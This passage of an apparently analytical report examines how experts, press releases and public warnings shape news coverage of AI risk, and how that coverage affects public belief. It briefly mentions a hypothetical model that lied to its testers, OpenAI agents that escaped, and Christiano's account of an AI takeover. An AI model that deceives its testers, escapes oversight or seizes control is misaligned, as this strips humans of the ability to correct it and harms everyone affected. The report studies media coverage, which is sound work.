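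Press releases may also determine whether journalists cover a study at all. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* (Fuoco, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2023) looked at 273 papers on the health effects of PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals. The 17 papers with a press release had an average score of 156 on an index of attention in news and social media, while the rest averaged 7.4. Universities presumably promote the papers they expect reporters to like, so the releases can't account for the whole difference. The index also doesn't measure whether the coverage is accurate.

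### A trial of press releases

In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested changes to press releases. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases shortly before publication, and they randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" or "linked to" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on what the study could show, for example that an observational study can't establish that wine caused the cancer. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

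The press offices could reject the suggestions. Two researchers then coded the 2,257 news stories about the press releases, without knowing which group each release was in.

Randomisation should spread careful press officers, tempting findings and diligent journalists roughly evenly across the groups. If the news then differs between groups by more than chance would explain, the suggestions must have caused the difference.

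The effects were small by this test. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the team had suggested changes to the claims and 52% when it hadn't, a statistically significant difference. The articles' main claims matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of cases. Explicit statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the team had proposed one and 10% when it hadn't. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant. The headline result is also a little odd, because changing the claims alone seemed to have no effect (49%, against 52% in the control group). The improvement came from the group that received both kinds of suggestion, at 62%.

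The trial had little chance of finding large effects, because the press offices had already become more cautious before the researchers suggested any changes, and they rejected many of the suggestions. As a result, the press releases that reached reporters were similar in every group. The main claims matched the evidence in 91% of the releases where the researchers had suggested changes to those claims, and in 82% of the others.

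Adams and colleagues therefore also compared press releases by their final wording, whatever group they had been in. These differences were much larger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did and 32% when it didn't. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the press release contained one, and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. But this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, as the researchers say. The press officers who chose cautious wording may have been promoting different kinds of studies.

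The result for statements about cause and effect is still fairly convincing, because reporters almost never wrote one unless the press release had. The randomised figures also support it. The team's suggestions raised the share of press releases with such a statement by 23 points, from 17% to 40%, and the share of news stories with one rose by five points. So roughly one in five of the added statements reached the news, close to the 20% in the other comparison. This is only a rough check, because the five-point rise could be chance.

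The trial also supports Sumner and colleagues' findings on publicity. Press releases were equally likely to get coverage (55%) whether or not the team had suggested more accurate claims.

Some experimental evidence and a good deal of correlational evidence suggest that scientists can improve an article by improving the press release. The evidence for outside comment is only correlational, because Adams and colleagues didn't vary whether reporters received an independent expert's opinion. A scientist who wants accurate coverage of her own paper should probably start by correcting the press release. She can't do this for other people's research, where a comment to the reporter may be her only influence.

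### The campaign for hybrid embryos

The studies of press releases concern individual papers, but scientists sometimes organise to influence coverage of a whole subject. The best-documented case is the British debate over animal-human hybrid embryos. Researchers wanted to produce stem cells from embryos made with animal eggs because human eggs were scarce. Tabloids reported the idea in October 2006 under headlines such as "Frankenbunny" and "Moo-tant", and in December the government proposed a ban.

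Scientists, research funders, medical charities and sympathetic MPs formed a coalition to oppose the ban, and the Science Media Centre (SMC) coordinated its work with the press. The coalition held an emergency briefing in the first week of January 2007. The title of the SMC's *stem cell scientists seize the media agenda on human-animal embryos* suggests how the organisers saw it. In April, 223 charities and patient groups wrote to the prime minister. The government changed its mind in May, and a year later MPs voted to allow the research.

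Williams, Gajevic and colleagues coded 427 newspaper items published between January 2006 and December 2008 for *UK National Newspaper Coverage of Hybrid Embryos*. Supporters of the research supplied 53% of the 646 quotations and opponents 34%. They classed 45% of the items as broadly in favour and 20% as broadly against. Science and health reporters were especially likely to quote supporters, while political reporters divided their quotes more evenly.

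The coverage was clearly favourable, but the study can't show that the campaign caused this. The team classified most items by counting the sources and arguments on each side, so an article that quoted several supportive scientists usually counted as favourable whatever its tone. The early coverage may also have been less hostile than the scientists remembered. Williams and colleagues found that the text beneath the "Frankenbunny" headlines was fairly balanced and discussed the science soberly. Supporters' share of the quotations fell from 63% in 2006 and 2007 to 49% in 2008, after Catholic bishops joined the debate and Parliament took it up.

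It is harder to say whether the coverage became more accurate, because the study counted who spoke and which arguments appeared, not how many statements were true. Some of the scientists' points were factual. They explained that they would destroy the embryos within 14 days and never place them in a womb, and that the embryos' DNA would be about 99.9% human. A reader who had seen the Sun's picture of a man with a cow's head presumably understood the research better after learning this.

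The scientists' most common argument, however, was that the research might lead to treatments for incurable diseases. Almost three-quarters of the items mentioned this possibility, while fewer than 4% mentioned any medical risk. Critics challenged the promise of treatments in only 17 items. The five scientific arguments that newspapers repeated most were also the main points of an SMC guide for journalists, and reporters often stated them as facts without giving a source. The campaign therefore probably made the coverage more accurate about the laboratory work, but it may also have made readers too hopeful about the treatments that would result.

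Williams and Gajevic (2013), in *Selling science*, added interviews with 16 journalists, press officers and sources. They concluded that the scientists had won "a convincing media victory", but worried about the effect of such campaigns on the independence of the press and the openness of debate. The campaign's supporters judged it by whether the public heard from the scientists and the government changed course. In a pamphlet described in Understanding Animal Research's *Hype, hope and hybrids*, the science writer Geoff Watts said that the effort had "paid off" in both respects. But the pamphlet was Fiona Fox's idea, and a change in government policy doesn't show that the newspapers got the science right.

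Some of those involved wondered whether a similar campaign could have rescued GM crops or the MMR vaccine from bad publicity. Williams and colleagues were doubtful. In both cases, the public had feared real harm to children or the environment, and a scientist with credentials had disagreed with the mainstream. By contrast, hardly any scientists spoke against hybrid embryos. The newspapers quoted scientists and research funders in favour 177 times and against three times.

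### Quoted but outnumbered

An article can quote a good expert accurately and still mislead readers about what experts think. The usual example is false balance, which means giving two views similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one. American journalists did this for years when covering climate change. Sara Shipley Hiles, a science journalist and academic, told The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, that journalists had often presented climate change as "a 50-50 story" although the evidence for human-caused warming was already strong. A climate scientist could have answered every reporter's call and appeared in all of those articles without correcting the impression that experts were evenly divided.

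In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) chose 386 prominent contrarians, people who publicly reject mainstream climate science, and the 386 most cited climate scientists in their collection of research papers. They searched about 100,000 English-language articles for the names and found that the contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists did.

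Most of the contrarians' lead over the scientists came from blogs and smaller websites. In 30 leading news outlets, the contrarians appeared in 2,482 articles and the scientists in 2,463. When Petersen and colleagues compared only the 224 contrarians who had published research with an equal number of scientists, the scientists appeared in 38% more articles in those outlets.

Even the overall figures are less damning than they look. The team found the contrarians through sources such as a list of conference speakers and a website that tracks climate disinformation, so it selected people who sought attention, including some politicians. It chose the scientists by their citations, and many highly cited scientists rarely speak in public. An article that exposes a contrarian's errors also counts the same as one that takes him seriously. The count does show that expertise doesn't guarantee much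 news coverage, but it doesn't measure how often reporters treated the two sides as equals.

False balance may not be the most common problem. In his 2019 thesis, *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, Merkley analysed more than 280,000 American news stories about ten issues on which scientists or economists largely agree, including vaccination, nuclear power and genetically modified food. He published this analysis as an article in 2020. The stories mostly favoured the arguments that experts accept, and only occasionally cited contrarian experts. But they very rarely mentioned that experts agreed, and usually did so in the middle of an argument between politicians.

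Merkley told The Journalist's Resource that reporters often quote a researcher without explaining whether colleagues share the researcher's view. Readers can't tell whether they are getting the conclusion of a whole field or one professor's opinion. An expert can reduce this risk by saying "most of us think this" or "I'm in the minority here", although an editor may cut the remark. The reporter can also easily ask the expert whether colleagues agree.

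### How far the findings apply to AI

None of this evidence comes from AI news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* examined more than 12,000 articles about AI's negative effects, but it sorted them by kind of risk and did not examine whether an expert's comment makes an article more accurate.

The health findings probably apply best to articles about a particular AI study. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model lied to its testers in 12% of trials. An outside researcher can check whether the instructions encouraged the model to lie, just as a doctor can check whether a coffee study was a randomised trial. Researchers who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe can still agree that an experiment doesn't support the headline written about it.

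The benefit would be harder to measure for AI stories than for medical ones. Bossema and colleagues used the scientific paper as their standard, which works fairly well because other scientists have reviewed it, though papers exaggerate too. Many AI stories start with a company's announcement, and some, like the one about Q*, start with a leak. If researchers used the announcement as the standard, a reporter who copied a company's inflated claims word for word would get a perfect score for accuracy.

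The findings about press releases should apply well to AI news, since AI reporters are just as short of time and also repeat companies' wording, as CBS News did over GPT-6.1 Astra. But independent AI researchers can't use the remedy that works for medical researchers, which is to correct the announcement before reporters see it. Outside comment may be more valuable in AI news than in health news, because it is often the only check on what the company says.

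On forecasts, however, no single expert can speak for all AI researchers, because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe. That disagreement would also make it hard for AI scientists to repeat the hybrid-embryo campaign, which benefited from having almost no scientists opposed to it. Merkley's advice is still useful when experts disagree, because a reporter with room for only one can add a sentence about how widely other researchers share that expert's view.

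## Whether public warnings by AI scientists changed coverage of AI risk

An expert who answers a reporter can improve one article, while scientists who sign an open letter want newsrooms to cover the danger more often and more seriously. AI scientists have issued several public warnings since 2023, and coverage of AI's dangers has grown a great deal. But AI coverage was already growing fast before the first of these warnings, and researchers have measured that growth much better than the warnings' contribution to it.

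### Three warnings in ten weeks

In March 2023, more than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned of existential risk. On 30 May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

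The signatories kept their statement to 22 words because they didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that listing 30 proposals would have diluted the message.

Editors can print a sentence that short in full, which avoids the distortion that the Centre for Effective Altruism feared from the mass media. But reporters still had to explain how AI might kill everyone. BBC News listed four dangers that the Center for AI Safety had described: chemical weapons, misinformation, power in too few hands, and people growing dependent on machines (list reproduced in Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). None of the four involves a machine seizing control for itself, which many of the signatories feared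 most.

Sceptics replied within days. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing the technology. Reporters therefore had both a warning and a dispute to cover, as they had with LaMDA.

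### Too little coverage or too much

That week, CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline". Some major outlets hadn't put an article about it on their home pages. The newsletter compared this with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when newsrooms reported the spread of the virus without conveying how serious it was.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the opposite complaint about the same period, that doomsday scenarios flooded the media. Its examples include *Time*'s June cover, with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY", and a headline about evil robots rising up like the Terminator.

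Using data from the monitoring firm NewsWhip, Corzo (2023) found in *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023* that outlets published more articles about AI in the first five months of 2023 than in all of 2022. The monthly rate was therefore at least 2.4 times as high. Readers' interactions with the articles, such as shares, rose from 15.8 million in 2022 to more than 17 million in those five months, or about 2.6 times as many per month. These figures cover all AI news, including product reviews, so they don't measure coverage of AI risk specifically.

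On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Interest had picked up from around 2017, well before any of the three warnings. Her total doesn't show how many articles followed each warning. Her search would also have missed some relevant articles, because the May statement uses the word "extinction" and an article could quote it in full without mentioning "existential risk".

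In 2023, for the first time, more newspaper articles about the apocalypse touched on AI than on nuclear concerns, according to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*. An annual count can't show whether this shift began before or after the scientists' public warnings.

CNN's complaint was about prominence and urgency, so none of this refutes it. A newspaper can run 50 articles on AI risk without putting one at the top of its home page. Researchers could test the complaint by using archived home pages to record which outlets featured the statement on 30 May, how high on the page it was and for how many hours. They could then compare its placement with that of the week's other big stories.

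It is also unclear how long the attention lasted. On 8 June, many British newspapers reported a warning from an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. The Times also reported American support for Sunak's planned summit on AI risk. About two weeks after the statement, Heaven was still discussing how many prominent people had joined in, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. So the subject stayed in the news for at least two weeks, with help from politicians. If the warnings encouraged Sunak to hold a summit, they also caused some of the coverage of it, even in articles that never mentioned the scientists.

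### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

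The average number of articles a month rose more than sixfold, from 132 to 842. The tenfold increase reported in the paper's abstract doesn't match these figures. The share of articles with at least one sentence about danger, including crime, weapons and deception, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

In a typical month, about 50 articles mentioned some danger before the launch and about 377 did afterwards. If the share of AI articles mentioning danger had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317. More than four-fifths of the increase therefore came from newsrooms publishing more about AI overall, and less than a fifth from articles being more likely to mention danger.

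The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, so the software had more sentences in which it could find a danger. The rise in mentions of danger is probably still real, because danger also increased from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels. The team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the growth in the number of articles could be somewhat exaggerated.

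Two results are consistent with the scientists' warnings having had an effect. The share of labels for warnings tripled, and vague references to AI's dangers became more common. The team had two people read 200 sentences about danger from each period. One classed 13% of the earlier sentences and 28% of the later ones as broad or unspecified threats from AI, and the other classed 16% and 30.5% that way. An open letter about extinction that doesn't explain how it would happen could well lead to such sentences. But one of the team's examples of a warning is about artists who object to AI-generated images, and much of the increase in sentences about danger concerned practical problems such as fraud.

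Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have found what caused any of these changes. Their later period covers the pause letter and Hinton's departure, but it begins nearly four months before the letter and ends the day after the extinction statement. According to CJR, online coverage of ChatGPT rose sharply in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and Google announced its own, so product news had started the boom before the scientists wrote their letter. The team has the date of every article, so it could easily split the later period at the letter and check whether the share of articles mentioning danger was already rising before then.

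### Which risks the news covers

The warnings did not make existential risk a common subject in news articles about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language articles that reported some harm or risk from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of them. Risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%. Effects on people's minds (14.2%) and harmful content (8.29%) were also more common than existential risk, while environmental damage (1.86%) was less common.

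These percentages leave out articles that mentioned no harm. Of the 42,853 articles about AI that the team started with, roughly 1,180 raised existential risk, which is under 3%. That figure is uncertain because a language model sorted the harms and often disagreed with the human coders. Still, the true share would have to be many times higher for existential risk to have dominated the news.

However, the average could hide a short burst of attention. If existential risk appeared in 20% of the articles about harm in June 2023 and 5% a year later, the average for the whole period could still be about 7%. Allaham and colleagues reported results by region and political leaning, not by month.

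The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* uses a different list of risks and 12,385 articles from six countries. American outlets supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles, which helps explain why social, economic and environmental harms came first overall. In four of the six countries, malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, came first:

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use |
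|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |

This list has no separate category for extinction. Extinction falls under failures and limits of AI systems, a category that also includes much less dramatic problems, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily. That category appeared in 20% of the American articles, but as a measure of attention to extinction, that figure is much too high.

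Coverage varied somewhat with outlets' political leaning. In the 27-country sample, outlets that a media-rating website classed as right-wing raised existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, against 6.8% for left-wing outlets. In writing about failures of AI systems, American right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable products. Right-wing outlets were also more likely to cover malicious use (43.1%, against 36.2% for left-wing outlets) and discrimination (36.1%, against 24.9%). But the misuse and discrimination they described were often of a different kind, such as governments using AI to promote left-wing views, or Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour.

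The gap on extinction is small, and the outlets on the right supplied few of the articles, but it makes it harder to believe that the scientists' warnings had the same effect everywhere. Region may matter too. In *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman used language models to infer the moral of 12,924 English-language stories about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and reported a bias towards caution in North American news. Editors in all four regions could read the same open letters, so local politics and newsroom habits probably explain part of the difference. But most of the scientists who issued the warnings live in the West, where journalists may have found them easier to reach.

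### The company heads' call

In September 2026, the most prominent call for slower AI development came from company heads. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay asking for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international rules (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media that development should be slower. The essay and their replies all appeared within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

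Employees of AI companies had spoken out before their bosses did. In July, senior staff at the biggest companies asked the US government in an open letter to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). A few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the industry, accusing both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). If these protests helped to persuade Amodei, scientists influenced the news through him, and a count of articles that quote scientists would not measure that influence.

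The company heads had an advantage over most scientists because they could slow their own companies down. An agreement among rivals to do so would be important news even to a reporter who thought extinction was science fiction. By 16 September, reporters had moved on to whether the plan would work (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026) and who opposed it (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*, 2026).

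Independent researchers were left to answer a question that the companies had raised: whether to slow AI development. On 15 September, New Zealand's Science Media Centre published a set of expert answers under the title "Should we put the brakes on AI?" Two weeks later, Fiona Fox's office in London gathered comments on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. It also asked about a slowdown, and its experts disagreed. Neither page shows how many newsrooms used the answers.

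By 2026, critics were complaining that the press was too alarmed, or alarmed about the wrong things. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption left out data centres and AI weapons while executives grew rich. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused reporters of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software had become as aware as a human and was about to kill everybody. He thought the technology industry had persuaded them to do so. According to the summary of *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

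These complaints suggest that AI risk had become much more prominent than when CNN found home pages that didn't mention it. But they are only three columnists' impressions, and the company heads' call was only one of several possible reasons for the change. Reuters had broken the story of the German wiki eight days before Amodei's essay, and OpenAI disclosed six more incidents four days after it. Attention lasted into October, but there was something new to report nearly every week.

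Scientists also kept speaking publicly about AI risk. In early October, *Time* published an essay by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, who put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill all humans at roughly 50%. He said he wasn't claiming precision and wanted to show that basic disagreements about safety remained unsettled. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, includes this caveat in its text but gives only the 50% figure in its headline.

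### The Hinton Lectures

On 9 November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began three evenings of lectures in Toronto, hosted by Hinton. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

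Reporters chose quite different headlines for the lectures. On the last day of the lectures, Nichols (2026) led with the pace of progress in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. Wells's subtitle the next day was "AI will probably kill most of us", attributed to a top AI researcher. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, put the three-year warning in her headline on 14 November. Constantin (2026) followed three days later with *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

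Wells's subtitle is stronger than the passage he quotes from the first lecture, in which Christiano said it was reasonably likely that many people would die if a takeover happened. Constantin's figure of 10% makes "high risk" easier to interpret. If the risk were 10% in each of the three years, the total risk would be about 27%, though Christiano may well expect the yearly risk to rise.

Two of the four headlines identify Christiano by his new seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and neither mentions his research. The editors presumably thought a warning from inside OpenAI was bigger news than one from a scientist. Interest in company insiders may also explain why Amodei's essay attracted so much attention. Four articles are too few to show how widely newsrooms covered the lectures, and nobody seems to have published a count yet.

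### Separating a warning from the events around it

Scientists tend to speak up when something alarming has just happened. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about a week before the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful. Some of the articles that followed the letter would have appeared anyway because of GPT-4. Warnings often coincide with both breakthroughs and policy debates. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites earlier research in which coverage of AI jumped at such times.

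Researchers could try to separate these causes with an interrupted time series, a method that uses the trend before an event to predict what would have happened without it. For AI news, they would calculate the share of AI articles that mention extinction or loss of control in each week, then fit an equation such as:

share in week t = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here T is the week of the warning, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the level and trend before the warning. The number c is the immediate jump after the warning, and d is the change in the trend. Together, c and d would show how long the added attention lasts. If the share jumped by four percentage points and then lost half a point a week relative to the old trend, after eight weeks it would be back to where it would have been without the warning.

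To credit the scientists, researchers would need to find a jump in coverage of AI risk at the date of the warning that the earlier trend doesn't predict. They would also need a comparison, such as the share of AI articles about copyright. A new model should lead to more articles about both copyright and extinction, while a warning about extinction should mainly affect coverage of extinction. The comparison would work less well for incidents such as OpenAI's escaped agents, which make reporters think about loss of control whether or not a scientist mentions it.

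Researchers should then repeat the analysis without the articles that report the warning itself, because hundreds of newsrooms might cover a letter on the day it comes out and then forget about it. If the warning changed the news agenda, reporters should also mention extinction more often in stories about something else, such as a product launch or an election.

The sample would have to be large. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 842 articles a month after ChatGPT's launch. At that rate, a 3% share would be about six articles a week. Chance alone could easily make that two in one week and 11 in another, so a modest effect would be undetectable. Even a huge sample wouldn't fully separate the effects of the three warnings of spring 2023, because each came before anyone could tell whether the effect of the previous one had faded.

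The Hinton Lectures would make a better test. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) advertised the dates in advance, so the organisers didn't choose them in response to that week's news. Coverage was already high after September, which would leave less room for an increase. Another incident that week could also distort the comparison. But researchers could count the articles now, and repeat the count for next year's lectures if Hinton holds them.

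## Whether coverage changes what the public believes and whom it trusts

News articles about AI risk have multiplied, but readers may skip, disbelieve or forget them. People who argue about the effects of coverage also tend to conflate four outcomes: awareness, accurate knowledge, concern and trust. Someone who has heard that some scientists fear extinction from AI is aware of the warning. She has accurate knowledge if she can also say roughly how many scientists agree, or why others don't. She may be very concerned or not at all, however much she knows, and she may or may not trust the scientists who gave the warning.

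Experiments show that warnings about AI can raise concern, at least briefly. Experiments on other subjects show that quotes from experts can make readers' impressions of what experts believe more or less accurate. There is much less evidence that talking to the press makes people trust scientists more. Research on whether coverage raises awareness relies mostly on search data and surveys, which can't establish a cause.

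### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Nancy Jecker and others think talk of extinction makes the public care less about the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

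Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines to sound like the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

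The table shows how far the headlines about existential threats moved these ratings, in points.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

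Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few will appear to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two results for existential harm and the +0.18 result for present harms remained statistically significant. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by about 7% of the length of the scale, and did not make them less worried about present harms.

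The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Relative to the length of its scale, this fall is about two-thirds as large as the main effect. But the third experiment, which had more participants, found a small difference in the other direction. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. The headlines probably distracted people from present harms only slightly, if at all.

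In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity, and suggests that some people answer such questions without thinking very hard about what that outcome would involve.

Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that people can discuss long-term risks without necessarily becoming less alert to present ones. A commentary on LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and called the distraction claim simply untrue. The experiments don't support that stronger claim. Participants read five headlines once, so their answers reveal little about what two years of such headlines would do. They could also rate every danger highly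 without having to choose among them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes several steps in the argument about institutions. In one version of that argument, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment, which in turn draws attention from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the talk of extinction. It adds that even hype caused by such talk wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to neglect present harms, and that AI companies have shown plenty of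 concern about harms that could damage their brands. These doubts are reasonable, but nobody in this argument has measured where the money or the legislators' time went.

### An evening with one expert

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard got much more exposure than five headlines provide. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects sufficiently advanced AI to threaten human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked further questions.

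In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but people had to choose among bands up to 20 points wide, so a few changed answers could move the median by a whole band. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times.

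Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This pattern is consistent with a talk persuading people mainly when the arguments are new to them, although ten experts is a very small sample.

The event had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to hear about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote the paper. People who answer the same question twice in one evening can also guess how the speaker hopes their answers will change, even when they answer anonymously. Kestin and Soares did not ask again a month later, so it is unclear whether the change lasted.

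The audience also became more confident, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people really changed their minds. The increase doesn't show that they knew more, because the survey had no question about what the arguments were, and an estimate of 70% can't be marked right or wrong.

### Being aware of a warning and acting on it

Some people who want the public to act on AI doubt that extinction is the right subject to focus on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of awareness, since someone who has just read a long article on AI risk may not need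 to look anything up. Even so, the reports of suicides prompted people to search in a way that the scientists' letters had not.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst. Because people had to pick a weakest message, a message could come last and still persuade many of them. The team also didn't observe whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. The paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children, a strategy that its result supports.

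If the result is right, scientists who fear extinction face an awkward choice between saying what worries them most, which may move few people to act, and talking about jobs because that message does better in tests. Campaigners routinely choose the message that tests better, but a scientist who did so would give up some of the candour that makes scientists worth quoting.

Knowing about a policy and supporting it can also have different causes. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people knew more about the European Union's AI rules if they were interested in AI and looked for information about it. Their support for regulation was linked more to trust, how risky they thought AI was, and whether they thought the existing rules went far enough. These are associations in a survey, but they suggest that an article explaining the rules could inform readers without making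 any of them more supportive of regulation.

### What readers think experts believe

Most readers can't assess the evidence on a technical subject, so their views depend a good deal on what they think experts believe. Psychologists have tested how false balance affects readers' impressions of expert opinion, but not with stories about AI.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a table showing how many experts were on each side of a question. The experts were film critics in some experiments and economists in others. Some participants saw only the table, and the rest also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough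 to guide government policy, even when nearly all the experts agreed. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about a third less likely to see a consensus.

This casts doubt on Merkley's advice that reporters should say how widely experts share a view. Readers may give two vivid quotes more weight than a sentence about how many experts agree with each. Reporters should probably include the sentence anyway. Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the table, so the experiments don't measure how much more mistaken people would have been without it.

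Koehler measured people's perceptions of expert opinion, not their own opinions on the issues. The earlier studies he reviewed had mixed results. Balanced articles about vaccines and autism made readers think experts were less certain, but in another experiment, adding a dissenting expert's comments had no reliable effect. A climate change study announced by Northwestern University (2022) found that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus.

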